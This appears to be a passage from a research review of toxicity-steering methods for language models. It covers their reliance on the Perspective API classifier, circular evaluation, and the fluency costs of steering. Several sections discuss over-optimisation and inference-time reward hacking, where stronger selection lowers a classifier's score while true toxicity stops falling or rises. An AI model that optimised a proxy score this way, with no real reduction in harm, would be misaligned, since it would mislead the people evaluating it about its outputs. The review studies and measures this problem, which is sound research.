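Diaconescu and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds little support because the benefit of steering varied widely between runs. The safety-trained models in all these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. TIDE, the newest method, has results only for base models.

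## At which points do these methods rely on an outside toxicity classifier?

An outside toxicity classifier, most often Perspective API, can enter this research at five points:

- training labels: researchers use its scores to mark texts as toxic or non-toxic when they train the steering component, such as a guide, an anti-expert or a reward model;
- training text: they use its scores to choose which texts a model trains on;
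- steering signal: the program queries the classifier during generation and steers by its scores;
- test prompts: researchers use its scores to choose the prompts;
- final grade: they use it to score the results.

The table shows what seven methods used at each point. The DAPT entries describe the version in the RealToxicityPrompts paper, and the others describe each method as it appeared in the paper that introduced it. "Human labels" are people's judgements of comments that Jigsaw released for its public competitions.

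| Method | Training labels | Choice of training text | Steering signal | Choice of test prompts | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Human labels | No outside classifier | Its own small classifier | Group names and adversarial triggers | Four volunteers |
| GeDi | Human labels | No outside classifier | Its own guide | A separate classifier | Human raters |
| DExperts | Human labels | No outside classifier | Expert and anti-expert | Perspective | Perspective and human raters |
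| DAPT | None | Perspective | None | Perspective | Perspective |
| RAD | Human labels | No outside classifier | Its own reward model | Perspective | Perspective |
| SASA | Human labels | No outside classifier | Boundary in the base model's vectors | Perspective | Perspective |
| TIDE | None | None | Perspective | Perspective | Perspective, with a check by Detoxify |

Of these methods, only TIDE queried Perspective API while generating text. A developer can train and run DExperts, RAD or SASA without it, but most of the published evidence for all three consists of Perspective API scores.

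The original tests of PPLM and GeDi did not use Perspective API. Krause and colleagues took GeDi's prompts from the Jigsaw comments and filtered out the plainly toxic ones with a RoBERTa language model they had trained to classify toxicity. Later researchers, including Liu and colleagues, used Perspective when they compared both methods with others on RealToxicityPrompts.

The "challenging" prompts in that dataset depend on Perspective twice. Gehman and colleagues first used its scores to sample the sentences. They then identified 1,225 prompts for which each of their five unsteered models produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9. The 1,199 challenging prompts in later papers appear to come from this group. If Perspective overrates a harmless phrase, prompts that often lead to that phrase are more likely to be in the set, and a steering method then gets credit for avoiding the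 phrase.

Researchers also use a classifier to choose a method's settings, which the table leaves out. Even a method that never trains on Perspective scores can therefore be tuned to do well on them. Liu and colleagues set DExperts' control strength after comparing toxicity and fluency at several values, presumably using Perspective scores, their automatic measure of toxicity. For TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias searched a grid of 126 combinations of settings on about 100 highly toxic examples from RealToxicityPrompts.

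### What the DExperts models learned from

Hartmann and colleagues write that researchers used Perspective scores to generate training labels for toxicity datasets and "for controllable-generation methods such as DExperts". This differs from the table and is wrong about the expert and anti-expert, because the DExperts paper states that both learned from "human-annotated comments".

In the DExperts paper, Perspective API scores also determined which prompts were available, which of those counted as non-toxic, which web documents were used for the DAPT baseline, and how every method's output was graded.

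Hartmann and colleagues' description does fit two methods in the RealToxicityPrompts paper, which they cite for the same claim. One trained GPT-2 to write under a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label, and the other gave each token a fixed toxicity score. For training, both used web documents that Perspective had scored.

The difference matters because a model trained on Perspective's scores would learn to imitate the classifier later used to evaluate it, including mistakes that only Perspective makes. DExperts' small models were not directly exposed to those mistakes. They could still share other mistakes with Perspective, because both sets of training data came from Jigsaw.

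### How Perspective API was built

In 2020, the English toxicity model was a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns in text. According to Gehman and colleagues, Jigsaw had trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its AUC was 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment from the test data would score higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. Later versions covered 18 languages and were trained on 38 million records.

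Comments differ from the text that language models write. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% figure to justify stopping TIDE at a score of 0.5, although the 80% figure is the relevant one for generated text.

#### What the annotators judged

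Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude, in a broad sense, and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instructions for annotators required only one of the two. Friendly swearing between two regular commenters, for instance, might count as toxic because it is rude, even if it would not drive anyone away. The model therefore learned a broader category than the public definition describes.

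The link between rudeness and leaving is uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts made people spend less time on their social media feeds. Some readers leave when a discussion turns hostile while others stay to watch or join in, so a single label cannot describe the effect on everyone.

Jigsaw did not identify the annotators or fully document how they worked. So outside researchers can measure how Perspective scores different kinds of text, including dialects and mentions of identity, but cannot tell whether a difference comes from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw.

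#### What the model reads

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. In the usual steering test, it scores only the continuation, not the prompt. If a model writes "all of them should be sent back", the text is harmless after a prompt about faulty telephones and hostile after one about refugees, but it gets the same score in both cases. DExperts' small models do receive the prompt, so the steering can respond to context that Perspective lacks.

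Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. This does not affect continuations of 20 tokens, but it may have affected DAPT. By Liu and colleagues' figures, DAPT's training documents averaged about 420 tokens, or very roughly 2,000 characters. If the limit applied in 2020 and the researchers submitted whole documents, the scores used to select them covered only about the first quarter of an average document.

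### Is the score a probability?

Gehman and colleagues interpret a score of 0.8 as an 80% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the model with isotonic regression. This procedure takes texts with known labels, compares the model's raw scores with the share of texts that are toxic, and fits a rising curve that converts each raw score into a probability. If 80% of the texts at some raw score are toxic, the calibrated score is 0.8.

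Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation. Citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, they say the scores were normalised on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. They conclude that a score does not correspond to how common or severe toxicity is, or to how many annotators would agree.

The two accounts are compatible. Isotonic regression can produce real probabilities, but they apply only to a collection with the same share of toxic texts as the calibration data. For a different share r, Bayes' rule converts a score s as follows:

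odds of toxic = s / (1 − s) × r / (1 − r)

This assumes that the toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise resemble those in the calibration data. The table applies the formula to three collections.

| Perspective score | Probability of toxic if 50% of texts are toxic | If 10% are toxic | If 2% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 31% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 84% | 50% |

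Gehman and colleagues cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive or toxic. If 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, a text with a score of 0.5 is very probably harmless, and it would need a score of about 0.98 to be as likely toxic as not. After very hostile prompts, where perhaps half the continuations are abusive, a score of 0.5 means roughly an even chance that the text is toxic, which is how Gehman and colleagues interpreted it.

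The name "toxicity probability" is misleading because, after ordinary prompts, the metric's cut-off of 0.5 may be far too low to identify text that is more likely toxic than not.

The conversion preserves the ranking of individual texts, but it can change which of two methods has the better average. Suppose the worst continuations on two prompts score 0.50 and 0.50 for method A, and 0.10 and 0.85 for method B. Method B has the lower expected maximum toxicity, 0.475 compared with 0.50. If 2% of texts are toxic, the scores convert to probabilities of 2% and 2% for A, and 0.2% and 10% for B, so A now has the lower average. Small differences in expected maximum toxicity thus depend partly on the scale of the scores.

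### Why human labels do not make the grader independent

The human labels used to train DExperts, RAD and SASA have much in common with those behind Perspective, so they are not a fully independent standard. Jigsaw supplied both the competition data and the scoring service. Both sets of labels come from people reading online comments, and both reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

This can produce shared errors. Suppose annotators often marked harmless comments as toxic because they contained a swearword. An anti-expert trained on those comments would learn to associate the swearword with toxicity, and DExperts would make it less likely to appear. Perspective would have learned the same association, so it would rate the steered text as less toxic even though readers were no better off.

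The opposite error would also be hard to notice. If annotators overlooked politely worded prejudice, the anti-expert would not steer generation away from it and Perspective would not penalise it.

To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose the variance in a steering component's scores has three independent sources. Real toxicity accounts for 60%, errors common to models trained on Jigsaw labels for 20%, and errors specific to this component for 20%. These percentages are invented. If the scores follow a normal distribution, choosing texts that score 1 point less toxic lowers real toxicity by 0.6 points on average, and the two kinds of error account for the other 0.4.

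| Grader | Improvement it reports | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The steering component itself | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Another classifier trained on Jigsaw labels | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A grader with unrelated errors | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Using a different grader removes the steering component's own errors from the result, but removing errors the two share requires a grader with a different origin. Hartmann and colleagues similarly argue that when Perspective is tested on labels from the same annotation scheme as its training data, good agreement shows that it has learned the scheme, not that the scheme measures toxicity well.

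They apply this to Detoxify too. Detoxify is open, so researchers can keep using a fixed version, but its training data came from three Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits the company's concept of toxicity. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention.

### How circular are the results?

Hartmann and colleagues argue that toxicity research has become circular. Researchers train models on Perspective's labels, test them on benchmarks that Perspective has labelled, and use Perspective to grade the results. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes then does well because it is judged by labels and scores that contain the same mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used Perspective, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data.

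Filtering training data with Perspective can extend this circularity to the base model. If a developer removes everything that Perspective flags before training, the model learns less from the kinds of text that Perspective wrongly flags, and scoring the model with Perspective later cannot reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues say that Google and DeepMind have filtered data in this way. GPT-2, the base model in much of the steering research, is not affected because OpenAI filtered its training data with a blocklist instead.

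How far the argument holds for steering varies by method.

#### TIDE

The argument applies best to TIDE, because it steers using the same Perspective score that is used to evaluate it in the main test. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE, unlike the methods they compare it with, has "access to the ground-truth oracle" during generation.

Their additional test with Detoxify roughly shows how much this helped. On GPT-2 large, TIDE and RAD at β = 50 produced text of nearly equal perplexity (5.53 and 5.50), so the comparison is fair in that respect.

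| Grader | Expected maximum toxicity, TIDE | Expected maximum toxicity, RAD at β = 50 | TIDE's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.156 | 0.209 | 25% |
| Detoxify | 0.114 | 0.121 | 6% |

About three-quarters of TIDE's lead disappears when Detoxify, rather than Perspective, scores the same texts. Detoxify gave the unsteered models' text about the same toxicity scores as Perspective did, so the drop is not simply due to Detoxify scoring all text lower.

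But Detoxify's training data include the competition comments used to train RAD's reward model, so it may share RAD's errors and underrate the toxicity of RAD's texts. TIDE's real advantage could therefore be larger than 6%. TIDE can work with any scoring function, so the researchers could also reverse the roles by steering with Detoxify and grading with Perspective.

#### DAPT and the methods trained on Perspective's labels

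DAPT's evaluation is circular in a less direct way. Gehman and colleagues trained the model on documents with an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.021 and a maximum of 0.032, then used Perspective to score its output. The model could have learned to write text that gets low Perspective scores, whether or not people would find it less toxic.

This makes the DExperts paper a useful test of the circularity argument. DExperts' toxicity probability was only about a third of DAPT's, although DExperts learned from human labels and DAPT was trained on text selected with Perspective, the classifier also used to score the outputs. If that overlap were a major advantage, DAPT should have done better, so circularity cannot explain DExperts' lead.

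The results for the two other methods that learned from Perspective-scored documents support the same conclusion, since both lowered GPT-2's toxicity far less than DAPT did. Training on Perspective's scores is evidently not enough to do well when Perspective also measures the toxicity. How a method uses its information matters more, at least for differences this large.

#### DExperts, RAD and SASA

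For these three methods, the steering component and the grader are separate but related, as in the middle row of the invented example. Perspective's scores may therefore exaggerate how much the methods reduce toxicity, and it is impossible to tell by how much from the scores alone. Comparisons between the three are safer, because all of them learned from comments in the same Jigsaw competition, so any errors they share with Perspective should help them to a similar degree. Stronger steering may still benefit more from those errors, so a method's lead could grow with its control strength without a matching drop in toxicity.

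*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) deliberately used a different classifier to filter the model's output for one of its methods, and used Perspective only to grade that output. This prevents the method from exploiting mistakes that only Perspective makes. The paper also tested models trained on data that the researchers had filtered with Perspective, and the circularity argument applies more strongly to those models.

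#### PPLM and GeDi

The original results for PPLM and GeDi avoid this circularity because people graded the texts. The raters noticed clear improvements, though in Dathathri and colleagues' test of PPLM only in texts generated after adversarial triggers. Both methods' steering components were trained on human-labelled Jigsaw comments, so labels of this kind can produce improvements that other people notice. Both tests were small, however, and neither compared the raters' judgements with Perspective's scores for the same texts.

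## Does a lower toxicity score mean less toxic text?

A lower toxicity score usually means less toxic text, but the score becomes less informative as it approaches zero. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared human toxicity ratings with Perspective's scores for the same detoxified texts and found that, on average, both fell together. After strong detoxification, however, most of the texts that still scored as highly toxic were harmless according to the human raters.

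### Selecting on a score also selects its errors

Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that it stops tracking the quality it stands for. A simple model shows how this can happen:

score = true toxicity + error

Suppose a base model is equally likely to write any of these four continuations, with invented numbers.

| Continuation | True toxicity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open insult | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.85 |
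| B: politely worded slight | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| C: neutral remark | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
| D: friendly remark with a mild swearword | 0.05 | +0.25 | 0.30 |

A program picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(−β × score), the rule that reward-augmented decoding (RAD) applies to equally likely tokens.

| Control strength β | Average score | Average true toxicity |
|---|---|---|
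| 0 (unsteered) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Always the lowest score | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Mild steering mostly removes A, which scores high because it really is toxic. The scores of the other three differ mainly because of the classifier's errors, so stronger steering shifts the output towards B, whose score is too low. True toxicity then rises while the measured score keeps falling.

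This reversal does not always happen. In the previous section's example with normally distributed errors, real toxicity kept falling, though by only 0.6 points for each point the score fell. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that for several selection methods, including keeping the best of n samples, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They call improvement followed by decline inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement, so data are needed to show which pattern applies to toxicity.

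### What human raters found after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on the C4 web collection. They made it less toxic in three ways:

- Training-data filtering: they removed documents above a chosen Perspective score and trained the model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- Output filtering: the program generated up to four continuations and stopped when a separate BERT classifier scored one below 0.01. If none scored that low, it kept the one with the lowest score.
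- PPLM: they steered the model with Dathathri and colleagues' gradient method.

The table shows Perspective's results on RealToxicityPrompts. Data filtering here means the strictest threshold.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Data filtering | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filtering | 0.31 | 0.05 |
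| Data and output filtering | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The researchers then had at least three people judge each of 300 texts per setting. Raters saw the prompt and decided whether the continuation added to its toxicity. Because high scores had become rare, the researchers included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this when calculating averages.

Average human toxicity ratings largely fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the text less toxic. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the average rating fell from about 0.10 to 0.03 under the strictest data filter, where 0 means every rater found the text non-toxic and 1 means every rater found it toxic.

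#### Why the remaining high scores were mostly wrong

Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, however, raters found a smaller share toxic as detoxification got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. Many of the false positives mentioned identity groups.

A successful method should produce this result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and detoxification makes 95% of the toxic texts harmless.

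| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts out of 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Toxic texts with a high score | 900 | 45 |
| Harmless texts with a high score | 180 | 199 |
| Share of high-scoring texts that are toxic | 83% | 18% |

The classifier is no worse than before, but far fewer of the texts are toxic. The number of high-scoring texts falls by 77%, while the number of toxic texts falls by 95%. False positives can therefore make a method look less effective than it is.

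*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different technique, which edits a model's weights to prevent unsafe answers. A safety classifier flagged 84 English responses as unsafe before editing and 7 afterwards. Two human annotators counted 88 before and 3 after, so the classifier slightly understated the improvement, and at least four of the seven responses it flagged after editing were false positives.

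Further optimisation could lower the score without making the text less toxic. In the invented example, a developer could cut the number of high scores by another 80% just by stopping the model from writing the 199 harmless texts. Welbl and colleagues likewise doubt that lowering their models' scores further would produce text that people find less toxic.

The evidence is weakest for the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods, because only three of its texts remained in the highest score band. The human ratings used as the standard are also imprecise. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The instructions did not specify whether sarcasm, quoted abuse or rudeness towards a hateful group counted as toxic.

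#### Which classifier still tracked the ratings?

If selecting texts with a classifier favors those it wrongly scores as less toxic, its scores should lose accuracy faster than those of a classifier not used in the selection. Data from Welbl and colleagues allow a partial test, because the team filtered the training data with Perspective and the output with BERT. The table shows how closely each classifier's ranking of the texts matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

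| Method | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Data filtering with Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filtering with BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Data filtering fits the prediction, since Perspective's correlation fell much more than BERT's. Output filtering does not, because BERT was used to select the outputs, yet its correlation rose slightly while Perspective's fell. Adding PPLM to both filters returned the correlations to about their starting values. Over-optimisation may explain some of these results, but agreement did not consistently decline as detoxification became stronger.

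### How often Perspective agrees with people

Perspective seems less accurate on machine-written text, even when no detoxification method has been used. Gehman and colleagues agreed with it on 80% of GPT-2 texts, compared with 88% of web documents. They checked only 100 texts of each kind, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. The correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores was also lower for GPT-2 texts (0.65, compared with 0.83 for web documents), and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

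Agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts people labeled toxic. If that share is 10%, a classifier that labels every text non-toxic matches the human labels 90% of the time. An agreement rate of 80% or 88% can therefore come from either a useful classifier or a poor one.

The usual 20-token continuations make scoring harder. Welbl and colleagues found that texts this short often give too little context to judge, and that cutting a text off after a fixed number of tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass" from a longer word. They gave their raters continuations of up to 100 tokens that ended with a complete sentence. Agreement between people and Perspective tended to be higher for longer texts.

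Direct comparisons by people avoid these problems, and they generally show smaller effects than automatic scores. For example, raters preferred DExperts to unsteered GPT-2 by only 10 percentage points. *Whispering Experts* (2024) reports a similar test of AURA, a method that intervenes on a model's neurons. Raters found the text with AURA less toxic in 35% of pairs and more toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in the rest. Both tests support the automatic finding that these methods reduce toxicity, but not the size of the reduction.

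### Toxic text that scores low

Perspective also scores some toxic text too low. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses implicit hate, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. They also cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduces SASS, a test set designed to expose such failures. It has 250 short examples in ten categories. Eight categories contain harmful text without obvious abuse, including blackmail, sexual harassment and stereotyping. One contains harmless text likely to get a high toxicity score, and one contains neutral sentences.

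Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a toxicity score of 0.36 and "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" a score of 0.67. It rated all 18 harmless examples with swearwords as toxic. It detected only 5% of the examples that the researchers considered toxic, while GPT-3, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, detected 52%.

The 5% figure is weak evidence about ordinary text. In each category, the researchers tested 15 of the 25 examples on Perspective while writing them, and kept harmful ones only if they scored below 0.5. They wrote the other ten without testing them, but used what they had learned about Perspective's weaknesses. Even if all the toxic examples that Perspective found were among these untested ones, it found at most about 15% of the toxic texts in that group. The researchers also provided the human scores themselves, although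 they rated the examples blindly.

On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech test, the gap between Perspective and GPT-3 almost disappeared, with F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.52. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that are flagged with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and a perfect score is 1. SASS therefore shows which kinds of abuse Perspective can miss, but not how often steered models produce them.

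### Does steering push toxicity into hidden forms?

A steering method that learns to avoid insults and slurs could leave politely worded prejudice unchanged, or even make it more common. If toxicity only shifted from explicit to implicit forms, classifier scores would fall but human ratings would not. Welbl and colleagues' raters could recognise implicit abuse, and their average toxicity ratings fell, which is evidence against a complete shift, though a partial one could still have occurred.

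More direct evidence comes from *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method of suppressing toxic text during training and compares it with RAD. When a classifier for implicit toxicity scored continuations from Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, RAD lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.548 to 0.286. RAD's reward model was trained on ordinary toxicity labels, but steering with it also removed much of the implicit toxicity, at least as this classifier measured it. Perhaps steering away from a hostile tone early in a sentence prevents both overt and implicit abuse.

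The result makes it unlikely that RAD simply replaces open abuse with implicit abuse. But implicit abuse could still make up a larger share of the remaining toxicity, and the classifier used to detect it also makes mistakes.

*CausalDetox* (2026) steered models on prompts from two collections of implicit hate by changing selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from earlier tokens. With Llama 3 8B on one collection, the toxicity score fell from 0.26 at the mildest setting shown to 0.10 at the strongest, but the fluency score also fell, from 1.44 to 0.31. The lower toxicity score may be partly because the text had become too unclear to offend. With Vicuna 7B, doubling the control strength raised the toxicity score in two of three comparisons.

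### Signs of over-optimisation in reward-guided generation

Most recent experiments on over-optimisation concern the general quality of a model's answers. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human preferences. They used the small models to choose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the larger model's rating of the chosen response rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports this rise and fall when selecting the best of many responses.

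Saglam and Kalogerias' results for toxicity contain a small sign of the same pattern. They steered GPT-2 large with RAD and scored the text with Perspective, which RAD does not use. The table shows the average toxicity score on two sets of prompts: BOLD, which is mostly neutral Wikipedia text, and AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke unsafe answers.

| RAD's control strength | BOLD | AttaQ |
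|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| β = 10 | 0.034 | 0.117 |
| β = 50 | 0.026 | 0.088 |
| β = 100 | 0.023 | 0.066 |
| β = 300 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| β = 500 | 0.032 | 0.039 |

On AttaQ, stronger steering kept lowering the score. On BOLD, the score fell until β = 100 and then rose, losing almost half of the improvement. This fits the simple model, in which strong selection acts mainly on errors once little real toxicity is left.

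The evidence is weak, however. All the BOLD scores are so low that a reader probably wouldn't notice a difference, and nobody rated these texts by hand. Scores for the three other base models rose little or not at all. The GPT-2 text also became much less fluent at the highest settings, and Perspective may simply score odd text slightly higher.

### Which remedies have researchers tested on toxicity?

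#### Stopping early

Saglam and Kalogerias have TIDE stop once the score falls below 0.5, to prevent over-optimisation and save computation. They did not test a version without this rule, so we cannot tell from their results whether stopping early improved the text as people would judge it.

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that calculates when to stop increasing selection strength. It uses responses that have both a steering score and a trusted rating to find the strength at which the trusted rating peaks. They did not test it on toxicity, but a developer could apply the same idea by asking people to rate samples at several control strengths and choosing the strength with the lowest toxicity rating.

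#### Softer selection and caution

Another remedy is to choose randomly among the good candidates, giving better-scoring ones a higher chance, so that one large scoring error matters less. The example with four continuations used this rule, and β = 5 gave less toxic text than always choosing the lowest toxicity score. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' simulations, the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, this kind of random selection, when well tuned, still gave 10% higher true quality than always taking the top-scoring response.

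*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported smaller gains in models that control robots. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 48.7% to 53.0% in one condition and from 47.8% to 52.2% in another. RAD and SASA already draw tokens at random from adjusted probabilities, so for them soft selection amounts to using a moderate control strength.

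*From Curiosity to Caution* instead applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of giving less weight to uncertain rewards. Applied to toxicity, this would mean giving less weight to a very low score on text unlike the classifier's training data, but the published evidence is from other tasks.

#### Combining classifiers

Averaging several classifiers cancels out some of their individual errors. Take the previous section's invented split of 60% real toxicity, 20% shared errors and 20% individual errors. Averaging four such classifiers would cut the individual errors to 5% of the original total and raise the share due to real toxicity from 60% to about 71%. Adding more similar classifiers could not raise it above 75%, because averaging leaves the shared errors in place.

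Khalaf and colleagues list such ensembles among earlier remedies for over-optimisation and note that they require extra resources. None of the toxicity experiments described here used an ensemble for steering. Welbl and colleagues' correlations suggest that an ensemble could help, since BERT and Perspective lost accuracy in different settings.

#### Grading with a different classifier

Researchers have tested this remedy on toxicity several times, including in Welbl and colleagues' work on output filtering and in the Detoxify check on TIDE. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports scores from Perspective as well as from the RoBERTa classifier that guided its method. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the method's text scored as less toxic than text from the methods it was compared with.

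Scoring texts with a second classifier can reveal over-optimisation against the first but does not prevent it. People have to read low-scoring texts as well as high-scoring ones to find toxicity that both classifiers miss. For their human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues drew 70% of the texts from the two lowest of four score bands.

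## What does steering cost in fluency, variety and speed?

Readers often notice little loss of quality from moderate steering, but strong steering can make text incoherent. The size of this loss is uncertain because perplexity is an unreliable measure of quality and human raters in different studies disagree. Nearly all steering methods also need extra time or memory.

### Why steering can damage text

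Steering scores each token on how well it fits the text, according to the base model, and how harmless it seems, according to the guide. A high control strength gives harmlessness too much weight. Suppose that after "The bus was", the base model gives "late" a probability of 0.60 and "purple" 0.02. Angry comments often mention lateness, so the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability might be 0.8 for "late" and 4 for "purple". Under the DExperts formula, "late" is six times as likely as "purple" when the control strength α is 1, and the two are almost equally likely when α is 2. When α is 3, "purple" is about four times as likely as "late", although neither word is toxic.

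A steered model chooses one token at a time, so it can also start a phrase that it has no good way to finish. The base model's probability for a word reflects all the ways the sentence might end, including insulting ones that steering will later block. A prompt can cause the same problem. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen2 a sentence that broke off after "full of" and the first letter of a swearword. Without steering, the model completed the word. With DSCD, it continued "I was a little snippy, I will admit", which avoids the swearword but leaves the phrase unfinished.

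Word filters are especially prone to this because they act only when a listed word is about to appear. When Ko and colleagues added a word filter to SASA, perplexity after challenging prompts rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

The guide's training text can also affect the style of the output. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the experts were trained on film reviews and tended to turn every text towards films. The positive expert alone produced text with a perplexity of 64.3, compared with 45.8 for the full DExperts method and 29.3 for GPT-2. Subtracting the anti-expert removes much of the style the two models share, but evidently not all of it.

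DExperts limits the damage to fluency by discarding tokens outside the base model's nucleus before it applies the experts. The nucleus shrinks when the base model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. After "the United States of", for example, "America" might have a probability of 0.98. A nucleus threshold of 0.9 would then leave only "America", whatever the control strength. A fixed list of the 20 most likely tokens would also include 19 poor candidates. With reward-augmented decoding (RAD) at β = 100, a candidate with a probability of 0.01 would overtake "America" if its reward were 0.05 higher. The nucleus offers less protection when the base model spreads probability widely, because it may then contain hundreds of tokens.

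### Perplexity and variety in the DExperts test

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to compute the perplexity of each method's text. To measure variety, they counted the distinct three-word sequences in the 25 continuations of each prompt and divided by the length of the text. A text of n words contains only n − 2 such sequences, so continuations of up to 20 words cannot score above 0.9.

| Method | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
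|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large pair | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| PPLM | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| DExperts, small pair | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| GeDi | 60.0 | 0.83 |

DExperts with the large expert and anti-expert models raised perplexity by 27%, about as much as DAPT and PPLM, but reduced toxicity far more than either. GeDi more than doubled perplexity.

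Using only the anti-expert made the text both less predictable and less varied. To see how this can happen, suppose the base model and the anti-expert both give one token a probability of 0.5, while a second token has a probability of 0.05 under the base model and 0.005 under the anti-expert. At α = 2, the second token becomes ten times as likely as the first. The program then picks the second token on most runs, which reduces variety, and GPT-2 XL gives that token a low probability, which raises perplexity. The anti-expert may rate the second token as unlikely only because people rarely use that word in online comments.

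Liu and colleagues also varied α between 1.0 and 2.2 on 1,000 non-toxic prompts. As α rose, toxicity fell and perplexity increased smoothly. They chose 2.0 as a compromise between toxicity and fluency. The curve for sentiment steering had a similar shape, and they chose α = 3.2 because stronger steering improved sentiment less for the same loss of fluency.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity rewards predictable text, even the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues found when a program always chose the most probable token.

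Perplexity also penalises text that is unexpected but harmless. After a hostile opening, an insult may be the most likely continuation, so any polite alternative raises perplexity. Suppose steering replaces a token that had a probability of 0.60 with one that had 0.05, and the rest of a 20-token text is equally predictable either way. Perplexity rises by a factor of 12^(1/20), or 13%. Two such replacements raise it by 28%, about as much as DExperts did, even if the new text is fluent.

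A few broken texts can greatly raise average perplexity. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 25 and one has 3,000, the average is about 55. In the sentiment experiment, PPLM's average perplexity was 142 for positive steering and 182 for negative steering, which Liu and colleagues attribute to occasional texts with extremely high values. A reader might notice nothing wrong in a few typical samples.

Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. Saglam and Kalogerias normally used a larger model from the same family as the base model. When they used Qwen3-14B for every family instead, the perplexity of unsteered text rose by 23% for GPT-2, 26% for Llama and 58% for Gemma. Llama's text had lower perplexity than Qwen's with same-family evaluators, but higher perplexity with Qwen3-14B. They conclude that same-family evaluation is right and that Llama is more fluent. But same-family evaluation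 scores each family with a different model, and these models split text into different tokens, so the scores cannot establish which family is more fluent. Perplexity is more useful for comparing methods on one base model with one evaluator.

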